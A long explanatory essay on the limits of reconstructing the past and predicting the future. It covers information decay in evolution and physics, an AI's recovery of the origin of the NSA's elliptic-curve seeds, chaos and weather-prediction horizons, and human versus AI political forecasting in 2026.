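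These interests are contingent secrets. A rival could read every public page the analysts had read and still not know which pages they had chosen or why. Officials have not disclosed what the hackers saw or copied, and no report has confirmed that it included search records.

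## Whether the unrecorded past can be reconstructed

Search logs exist because someone set up a system to keep them. Most events aren't recorded this way, so learning about them requires *traces*, features of the present that depend on a past event and so carry information about it. The clerk's practice throw left no trace that anyone could read, though some philosophers think such losses are the exception.

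### Why events are hard to hide

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), David Lewis argued that an event usually leaves many separate traces, and that each is nearly enough, together with the laws of nature, to establish that the event happened. For example, a stone dropped into a pond sends out a circular ripple, and someone who saw only a short arc of it could work out where the stone fell. But before the stone fell, there were not dozens of separate facts that each guaranteed it would.

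In 2002, the philosopher of science Carol Cleland based an account of historical science on this asymmetry. On this view, a detective has an easier job than a criminal, who has to remove every trace. Geologists can't rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs, but they don't need all of its traces to explain it. They propose rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for far better than the others. Here it was a worldwide layer of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and common in asteroids, along with quartz grains deformed by an enormous shock.

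Taken literally, Lewis's claim is too strong. Adam Elga showed this in 2001 with the example of an egg frying in a pan. Suppose someone changes the positions of the egg's molecules imperceptibly and then uses the laws of physics to calculate backward. In almost every case, the calculation leads to a past in which the egg was never in a shell. People rule out such pasts because they assume, usually without noticing, that the universe began in a highly ordered state. The assumption is reasonable, but without it, traces and physical laws do not establish what happened.

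### How traces fade

Elliott Sober pointed out in 1988 that the past is knowable only if the process connecting it to the present preserves information, which some processes don't do. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom and stops, so its final position carries no information about where it started.

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, studied how quickly evolution has this effect. By the data-processing inequality, information about a starting point can't increase as more random steps follow it. Usually it decays exponentially. Suppose a feature has two states, equally likely at the start, and flips from one to the other with a probability of 1% at each step. After one step, the correlation with the original state is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, and each further step multiplies it by 0.98 again:

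$$\text{correlation after } n \text{ steps} = 0.98^{\,n}$$

| Steps | Correlation | Best guess about the origin is right | Information left | Independent lines needed to be about 98% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% | 0.56 bits | 3 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% | 0.013 bits | 240 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 50.002% | about a billionth of a bit | 2.5 billion |

The last column assumes that many lines of descent started from the same origin and changed independently, so a majority vote among them cancels many of the errors. Together, the lines provide at most the sum of the information each provides alone. After 500 steps, a million lines therefore provide no more than about a thousandth of a bit in total.

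Real lines of descent are also related to each other. If all the survivors descend from one ancestor that lived 100 steps after the event, examining any number of them can reveal at most that ancestor's state, and the best guess about the event would still be right only 57% of the time.

If the lines keep splitting in two, the outcome depends on how often they split. William Evans and colleagues proved in 2000 that some information about the origin survives indefinitely if 2θ² is greater than 1, where θ is the correlation between one split and the next. With a 1% chance of flipping at each step, lines must split at least every 17 steps to meet this condition. If they split less often, their information about the origin eventually falls to zero. This matters to biologists who compare DNA. *How much can evolved characters tell us about the tree*, a survey of the mathematics, describes *site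 saturation*, in which sequences have changed so often since their common ancestor that they are essentially random with respect to each other.

Not all evolution erases the past at this rate. Sober and Steel used the Moran process, a standard model in which one member of a population reproduces and another dies at each step. If chance alone decides which, and there are no mutations, a variant that starts in 90% of the population has a 90% chance of taking over. The winner then stays in place, so it permanently carries some information about the starting mix. If selection strongly favors one variant, that variant wins from almost any start and the information is gone. A more general theorem in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (2015) shows that in any random process where the next step depends only on the current state, two starting points never become easier to tell apart over time.

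Copying can greatly slow the decay. *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (2016) finds that systems whose variety grows without limit eventually lose all statistical information about their past, even if almost all of it survives each step, but that information stored in strings of symbols can last. If a copyist keeps three copies of the two-state feature and resets them all to the majority after every step, an error requires at least two copies to flip in the same step. The probability of that is only about 0.03%, and the correlation after 500 steps is 0.74 instead of 0.00004. Scribes who compare manuscripts preserve texts in a similar way.

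### Whether physics ever destroys information

Many physicists hold that nature never destroys information. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) notes that Laplace's deterministic universe preserves its initial data exactly for all time. The equations of quantum mechanics also preserve information in an isolated system. Stephen Hawking argued in 1976 that black holes are an exception. Most specialists now think he was wrong, though they don't agree on how the information gets out.

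This doesn't contradict Sober and Steel. The flips in such a model have causes that the model leaves out, such as a cosmic ray hitting a strand of DNA. Someone who knew about every flip could undo them all and recover the original state. The information has spread from the feature into its surroundings, so the question is whether anyone could gather it again.

Nobody could reconstruct the result of the clerk's practice throw. A five-gram die that falls 20 centimeters releases about a hundredth of a joule, which warms the air in a small room by less than a millionth of a degree, and by almost the same amount whichever number comes up. The difference between a 7 and a 2 is in the exact motions of air molecules, each of which collides with others billions of times a second. Some of the light that bounced off the die went out of the window, and nothing can travel fast enough to catch it.

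Part of the information may also be useless on its own, just as a one-time pad's ciphertext is useless without the key. Similarly, the physicist Don Page calculated in 1993 that someone who holds less than half of a thoroughly scrambled quantum system typically learns almost nothing about its overall state.

### Reconstructing dead people

Plans to resurrect the dead from their traces date back at least to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian philosopher who wanted science to gather the scattered particles of everyone's ancestors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept his late father's letters and papers, hoping that an AI can recreate him.

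By a rough count, such an archive would hold only a tiny fraction of the information a brain can store. Ten million words of English, far more than most people write, contain about 10^8 bits. A human brain has roughly 10^14 connections between its cells, and a study of rat brains by Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) suggested that each connection can store about 4.7 bits through its size. At that rate, the brain can store about five million times as much information as the archive contains.

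The comparison probably makes the task look too hard. Much of the detail in a brain may not matter to who somebody was, and relatives' memories, DNA and general knowledge about people would fill some of the gaps. An AI might well produce a likeness that satisfies the family. But if the father had a thought on a train one morning and never mentioned it, nothing in the archive would be different if he hadn't had it. The AI could still invent such a memory, but nobody could check whether it was true.

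In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler proposed making up for missing traces by having a computer in the far future simulate every possible human being. The simulations would include the dead, but also vast numbers of people who never lived, and nobody could tell which were which. Similarly, a list of all 10,000 four-digit codes contains the clerk's code but doesn't show which one it is. Someone who thinks an exact copy of a person is that person could still regard Tipler's plan as resurrection, but it would not recover any facts about the dead.

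A preserved brain might still contain the connections that held a person's memory and personality. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed that a person is finally dead only when these structures are too disrupted for any future technology to infer them. Nobody knows whether the brains frozen so far are preserved well enough for that to be possible.

### Where the NSA's numbers came from

In October 2026 an AI model worked out a detail from the 1990s that people had failed to recover from memory or through document requests. Elliptic-curve cryptography requires a specific curve, and in 2000 NIST adopted a set of curves, including P-256, which helps protect much of the web. The NSA had supplied a 160-bit number, or *seed*, for each of these curves. A hash function, which scrambles its input, turned the seed into one of the curve's coefficients, so nobody could choose the coefficient directly.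 But the NSA could have tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about, and it never explained where the seeds came from.

The NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas remembered hashing a sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise." Valsorda recounts in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* that Solinas's computer had been replaced and that none of the phrases he tried matched. Solinas died in 2023. According to Inc. Russia, the researcher Steve Weis requested the records in 2018, but NIST had none and the NSA stopped replying.

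An Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase, and it found the answer in under half an hour. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "It's just timestamps". The seeds came from lrand48, an ordinary random-number generator in the C programming language. It holds a 48-bit number, and at each step it multiplies that number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 48 bits. Its starting number therefore determines its whole output, and here that number was the computer's clock time in seconds since 1970.

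Claude reached this answer in four steps.

1. It guessed that the NSA had used a common generator from the 1990s and, as Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports, wrote a program that tested the seeds against 34 combinations of generators.
2. In four of NIST's ten seeds, every block of 32 bits began with a zero. The chance of finding this in at least four of ten random seeds is 1 in 5,810. It fits lrand48, which outputs only 31 bits at a time.
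3. The seeds for P-256 and the other prime curves, named after the type of arithmetic they use, kept fewer bits from each output. Claude recovered the generator's full 48-bit number from these with LLL, a standard algorithm for problems about lattices.
4. The generator runs backward as easily as forward, as Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, explains. Claude ran it back to a number with the form that the start command produces, in which the last 16 bits have a fixed value. The other 32 bits were the clock time.

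A seed is 160 bits long, but this procedure could not give it that much uncertainty. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so someone who knew the method and the years lacked only 26 bits of information. The rest of the seed could be calculated. The NSA's program drew 20 bytes at a time and tested whether they gave a usable curve, and the published seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd it tried. Debian's weak keys had the same flaw, although the NSA's seeds did not need to be secret.

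The match is too exact to be a coincidence. The highest position of any published prime-curve seed in its run is 7,026. With that many positions, 63 million start times and 34 generators, there are about 2^44 possibilities, so the chance that any of them would reproduce a given random 160-bit seed is about 1 in 2^116. The procedure reproduces ten such seeds in full from only six start times. Valsorda confirmed this with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Solinas's memory was therefore wrong, and searches for his phrase could not have succeeded.

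If the computer's clock was right, the run that produced P-256 began at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, which was Friday evening in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The dates are less certain than the matches, because four seeds for another family, the binary curves, give start times in February 1984, long before anyone would have needed those curves. Doubling these timestamps gives April 17, 1998, so the program may have halved the clock time.

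Several details are still unexplained. The seed for the binary curve B-163 does not fit, and it lacks the pattern of zeros found in the other four binary seeds. Each curve also needs a *base point*, a fixed point from which users calculate their public keys. Claude traced the base point of P-192 to a different random-number generator, but not those of P-224, P-256, P-384 or P-521. The NSA's program also skipped about half of the usable prime-curve seeds, including number 876 in the run for P-256. Valsorda tried several explanations, but none fit. He suspects there may have been a bug.

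news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* notes that nobody knows how often the NSA ran the program, so it could have chosen among the results. But Valsorda calculates that even a free choice of any second in those two years, and of any of the first 16 usable curves after it, would have given the agency barely 30 bits of freedom. The one published technique for exploiting such a choice assumed 70.

The pattern of zeros had been in the published standard since 2000, so lack of data was not the obstacle. If the NSA had generated its seeds by rolling dice, there would have been no pattern and no starting number to find.

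### Traces that nobody could read

People can easily conclude too early that a trace is gone. In *Making Prehistory* (2007), the philosopher Derek Turner gave dinosaur colors as an example of something scientists would never know. Three years later, two teams found that fossil feathers contained microscopic structures that had once held pigment. The shapes of these structures vary with color, and one team concluded that a small dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

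The scrolls of Herculaneum are another example. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD buried a library there and turned the papyrus to charcoal, so many of the scrolls fall apart when opened. Researchers now X-ray the closed scrolls with a particle accelerator, and software traces the rolled-up sheet through the resulting three-dimensional image and flattens it. Even then, the ink is hard to see because both it and the burned papyrus are made of carbon.

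In 2023 Casey Handmer noticed a faint cracked texture in scans of a charred scroll where there had been ink. Luke Farritor, then a student, trained a neural network to detect this texture and read the Greek word for "purple". He and two others soon recovered more than 2,000 characters from the same scroll. Their network examined patches smaller than a letter, so it could not have used knowledge of Greek to fill in words. Another virtual unrolling followed in 2026. Scanning can't recover text from parts of a scroll that burned away or crumbled.

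## How far ahead physical systems can be predicted

The laws of physics connect the present to the future as well as to the past, so forecasting is much like reconstructing lost events. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse a hundred years ahead to within a few minutes, but nobody can predict that far ahead whether clouds will hide it, mainly because small errors grow much faster in weather forecasts than in eclipse predictions.

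### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is *chaotic* if nearby starting states move apart exponentially, on average, while the system stays within bounds. A simple example is a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point. It turns 0.7316… into 0.316…, then into 0.16…. Someone who measured the starting number to four decimal places knows nothing about the result after four steps, because it depends only on digits they didn't measure. More computing power wouldn't help, since the rule is already easy to apply and the missing digits can't be calculated from the measured ones.

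The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate at which nearby states separate. If they start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, their distance after a time t is about δ₀e^(λt). A forecast starts with a measurement error of δ₀ and fails when the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the *prediction horizon*:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

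If Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states, a forecast beyond T is no better than the long-run average.

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the tolerated error is 32 times the initial one, the horizon is five doublings, or 10 days. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately adds (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Adding 40 days would take measurements a million times more accurate.

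Some physical systems can be predicted much further ahead than others. On an ideal billiard table, with balls 5.7 centimeters wide that travel about a meter between collisions, an error in a ball's path grows roughly 17-fold at each collision. An error of a thousandth of a millimeter therefore becomes as large as a ball after about four collisions, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only two or three collisions. The physicist Michael Berry estimated in 1978 that by the ninth collision, the gravity of a person standing next to the table makes a difference. After about a dozen collisions, the minimum uncertainty that quantum mechanics requires would spoil the forecast.

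The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that errors in their positions take about 10 million years to grow tenfold. At that rate, an error of 15 meters in the Earth's position today grows to 150 meters after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometers, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the Earth's position a thousand times more precisely would let us predict its orbit 30 million years further ahead.

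### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

The formula allows a horizon of any length if the measurements are good enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this might not be true of the atmosphere, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. A thundercloud can change beyond recognition in an hour, while a large storm system takes days. Errors in the small motions then spread to larger ones.

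Suppose errors take 24 hours to spread from eddies 200 kilometers wide to eddies 400 kilometers wide. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, this time shrinks with the two-thirds power of the size. The step from 100 to 200 kilometers therefore takes about 15 hours, and the step from 50 to 100 takes 9.5. Even if the errors start in infinitely small eddies, the total time is finite:

$$24\left(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{24}{1 - 0.63} \approx 65 \text{ hours}$$

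Better instruments can thus delay the errors' arrival in the 400-kilometer eddies from 24 hours to 65 at most.

Lorenz's argument for a finite prediction horizon depends on how the wind's energy is spread across scales. If energy falls off faster than the third power of eddy size toward small scales, small-scale errors don't grow faster than large-scale ones, and the horizon may have no limit. In the atmosphere, energy falls off at about the third power for large weather systems but more slowly below about 400 kilometers, where Lorenz's argument applies.

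People often credit this study with the idea that weather is unpredictable beyond two weeks, but *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the figure to an earlier estimate. That estimate was based on a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days.

### Estimates for real weather

Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that useful forecasts reached about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier. They ran the leading European weather model from starting states that differed by only a tenth of the usual measurement error, which extended the horizon by up to five days. At 15 days, the forecasts for January 2016 had little in common. One predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe, which had a severe cold spell.

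In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig cut the starting errors further in ICON, a German model that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. The forecast horizon grew steadily until the errors were about a tenth of their current size. Further cuts helped less and less, and the horizon leveled off at 12 to 13 days, although the exact figure depends on how much error a user tolerates. In ICON, the variance of the winds between runs eventually doubles about once a day, so the wind errors double about every two days. If the errors had grown at that rate from the start, cutting them to a thousandth of their current size would have added about 20 days to the horizon.

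Other estimates are longer. Simulations by Falko Judt, detailed enough to represent thunderstorms, suggest a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a calculation by Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang that puts the upper limit at 129 days, the time sunlight takes to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. They argue that sunlight brings in random quantum noise, which by then has erased all information about the starting state. Their method deliberately ignores how small errors grow, so even if 129 days is a valid upper limit, forecasts of 100 days may still be impossible.

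### AI forecasts beyond two weeks

Most AI weather models are neural networks that don't solve the equations of physics. They have learned from about 40 years of reconstructed weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, and they make longer forecasts by feeding their output back in. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used Google DeepMind's model GraphCast to search for better starting states.

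1. They ran a forecast from the standard reconstruction of the weather at some time in 2020.
2. They compared it with the weather that followed and calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error.
3. They adjusted the starting values slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process, gradually extending the forecast from two days to as many as 32.

The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in measuring the atmosphere. They reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and all 732 forecasts improved. In a set of 61 forecasts adjusted over the full 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33 days.

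Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the following month's weather to choose the starting state. That state therefore contains information about the outcome that no instrument had collected on the first day. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist and leave open whether anyone can find them in real time.

Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of this gap arose because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data. But a chaotic model responds strongly to small changes, so someone who knows how the weather developed can often adjust the model to match it, even if the atmosphere is less predictable. *Artificial intelligence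 pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, limits the claim to predictability "within AI models".

### Whether AI models reproduce real error growth

GraphCast's month of skill may reveal little about how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted if the model lacks the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz described. Selz and Craig tested six AI models with starting differences a thousand times smaller than current measurement errors. In their most detailed physical simulation, the variance between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no such rapid growth and behaved as if better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast did show rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise unrelated to rain. In two other models, the noise disappeared when the researchers used an ordinary processor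 instead of a graphics chip.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four AI models that produce many possible forecasts at once. Errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models reproduced the errors' rapid early growth poorly. Both studies ran their main tests from the same date, June 26, 2021, so repeating them on dates with different weather would be useful.

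The cause may be the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps showed no burst, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps had a burst much like a physical model's, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, a network trained only on the large, slow motions had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true one. Such networks seem to learn the average effect of small motions without picking up their errors.

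The same coarse data make it possible to simulate weather backward in time, which normally fails because tiny errors grow rapidly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network that could reconstruct past weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for a similar network running forward.

Vonich and Hakim argue that small errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the missing burst would not be a defect. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable on this question because the AI models contradict each other and known physics. But the evidence for a two-week limit also comes from simulations, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one eddy changed. Vonich and Hakim suggest starting a detailed physical model from the adjusted states, which would be a better test. Until then, a limit of two to three weeks for day-to-day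 weather has more support than a limit of a month.

### Chaos as a limit on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the idea that a great enough mind could foresee everything, as Laplace's intellect would.

1. Every measurement, theory and calculation has some error, and quantum mechanics guarantees an uncertainty that no instrument can remove.
2. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty grows exponentially until it spoils the forecast.
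3. Reducing the initial error extends the forecast only by the logarithm of the improvement.
4. There is therefore a ceiling on how well anything can predict such a system, even with unlimited intelligence.

This argument is convincing for the details of systems known to be chaotic, but a limit on prediction does not show that people are close to reaching it. If weather is unpredictable beyond two weeks, a superintelligence could extend current forecasts by only a few days. If Vonich and Hakim are right that the limit is later, it might extend them by weeks.

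Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about brains. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but don't always. Nobody knows whether the brain amplifies atomic-scale disturbances until they change behavior, or whether some stable level in between stops them. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable. If so, they argue, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

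They also suggest that chaos could make a brain much harder to copy in software, because a simplified model of each neuron might not be good enough. But a copy would not need to make exactly the choices the original would have made, just as a climate model can be realistic without reproducing the weather on a particular day.

### Averages, fresh observations and steering

Averages and probabilities often remain predictable in chaotic systems, as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated about 2,500 possible futures of the solar system over five billion years, shifting Mercury's starting position by less than a millimeter between runs. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could collide with Venus or the Sun. That 1% is a useful forecast even though nobody can say whether this will happen. On a shorter timescale, *Decision-oriented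 benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) found that some models' probability forecasts for the Indian monsoon had skill up to three weeks ahead.

Intelligence can still be useful in dealing with chaotic systems, because their averages may be predictable even when individual outcomes are not. In some chaotic systems, however, the probabilities also change unpredictably.

Frequent observation makes a short prediction horizon less of a handicap. A forecaster with a ten-day horizon and new data every morning always has a forecast for the next ten days. Each time the errors double, the forecaster loses one bit of information for each independent direction in which they grow, and new observations have to replace it. A forecaster can therefore keep track of a chaotic system, but only while they can keep observing it. Frequent observation does not help with decisions that must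 be made further ahead than the horizon, such as choosing the date of an outdoor wedding next summer.

An agent can also steer a system whose course it cannot predict. A cyclist can't predict how the handlebars will move over the next minute, but can correct each wobble as it happens. Chaos can reduce the effort needed to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA used repeated passes by the Moon and small amounts of leftover fuel to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet that was not its original target.

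The argument about manipulation is weakest where it moves from "unpredictable" to "uncontrollable", because something can be steered without being predicted far ahead. Someone trying to persuade another person doesn't need to predict the whole conversation, since each reply helps them decide what to say next. But they must stay in contact and correct course faster than errors build up, and the other person can end the conversation or ask someone else for advice.

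## Political events and private intentions

Political events are hard to predict because accidents can decide close contests, one person's choice can affect millions, and people react to forecasts about themselves. Nobody has equations for politics like those for the atmosphere, so nobody can calculate how fast the errors in a political forecast should grow.

### Accidents with lasting effects

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated a year later that a confusing ballot in one county had led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore, Bush's opponent, to vote for a minor candidate by mistake. A forecaster who knew every voter's preference but hadn't seen that ballot could still have named the wrong winner.

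Accidents like this would matter less if larger forces soon canceled their effects. After Abraham Lincoln's death, the British politician Benjamin Disraeli claimed that assassination had never changed the history of the world. Jones and Olken (2007) tested that claim in *Hit or Miss?* by comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones. Comparing countries that lost a leader with countries that didn't would be misleading, because assassins tend to strike during crises.

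Jones and Olken searched three American newspapers for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. In 251 of these, the attacker used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. Luck often decided whether the leader survived. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had kept him from flying back to Berlin and he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed bystanders. They checked whether countries whose leaders died had been similar the year before to countries whose leaders survived, on eight measures such as war and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference in eight could easily be chance.

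Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after assassins killed an autocrat than after they tried and failed. Later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow institutional procedures. Evidence suggests these effects lasted at least ten years. Killing the leader of a democracy had no comparable effect, probably because such leaders have less power to change institutions.

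This comparison doesn't show whether the deaths or the failures made the difference. A more speculative analysis in the same paper suggests that the deaths account for most of it, while failed attempts, which are three times as common, had a small effect in the opposite direction. So on average an attempt hardly moves a country toward or away from democracy, but makes its future less predictable. Even someone who knew in advance about the grenade in Uganda couldn't have predicted the outcome without knowing how it would bounce.

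### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. She loses a quarter of a point for every point above 50% in a published forecast, because some of her supporters stay at home. A forecast of 55% would produce a result of 53.75%. A forecaster who understands this reaction can publish 54% instead and be right, since 55 − 0.25 × (54 − 50) = 54. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that such a forecast always exists if the result changes continuously with the published number.

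The proof doesn't apply when the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly. Suppose a general will attack if and only if his opponent publishes a probability of attack below 50%. Any number below 50% guarantees the attack and any other number prevents it, so every number the opponent could publish is wrong. More intelligence wouldn't help, but keeping the forecast private would, unless the general could guess it. Even a good private warning can look like a false alarm if the defender prepares and the attacker gives up.

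### How skill falls with time

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did best on questions about the next year and were hardly better than random guessing on questions about three to five years ahead.

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. The project called its best performers, about the top 2%, *superforecasters*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. How far ahead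 someone can forecast therefore depends a great deal on skill, at least within a year.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the subject. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject-matter experts did equally well overall.

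### AI forecasters in 2026

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so an AI model can't have read the answers during training. As of October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, superforecasters still led by about 0.039 to 0.059 in spring 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

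Superforecasters' lead over AI models had largely disappeared by July, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system came from the startup Cassi AI. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. On the market questions, which often need judgment about one-off events, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

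However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone, although forecasters do better in teams, and seldom updated their answers. It also notes that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than those prices and that none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, demonstrably beat them. Matching the superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, since copying the market price would do about as well.

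The forecasting website Metaculus runs a comparison with fresh human forecasts. Ten of its best forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the humans' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of top bots against the human team, where zero means that they did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
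| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The humans' lead in both 2026 seasons was too small to be statistically significant. The spring comparison covered only 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might be slightly better. In the summer, however, four of the ten humans individually beat every bot.

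On September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict data center construction.

The Cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead, and the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best, as Hindustan Times points out. Luck also affects the placings because there are only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

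### What the scores reveal about the limit

If the available information gives an event a probability of p, the best forecast is p, and no forecaster with that information can achieve an average Brier score better than p(1 − p). For a 30% chance, this is 0.21. But nobody knows the true p for a real election or war, or therefore how much of a forecaster's score is unavoidable.

If humans and AI perform equally well, both could therefore be close to the limit or far from it. If an AI system did clearly better with the same information, that would show the humans had not reached the limit. If accuracy stopped improving as models got better, the models might have reached the limit, or they might share a weakness.

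Games offer a way to measure the remaining uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to count how often each outcome follows from the same position, or change one decision to see what difference it makes.

There is better evidence that current forecasters depend on fresh information. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a live test in which one AI system's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 3.6 times as high without web search. In another test, models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

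The tournaments also leave out much of what a strategist would want to know, such as how a rival would respond if blockaded. AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones about a year before Astral Codex Ten discussed them, and nobody has yet shown that newer systems have caught up. Nobody has shown that AI can make good long-range forecasts either. Even on short-range questions about AI progress, the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly been too cautious. One failure Astral Codex Ten cites is that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year.

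### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest, tested how well researchers could predict what happened to particular families in a study of American children born around 2000. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who reported the results in 2020, gave the teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams also got the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict six outcomes for other families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

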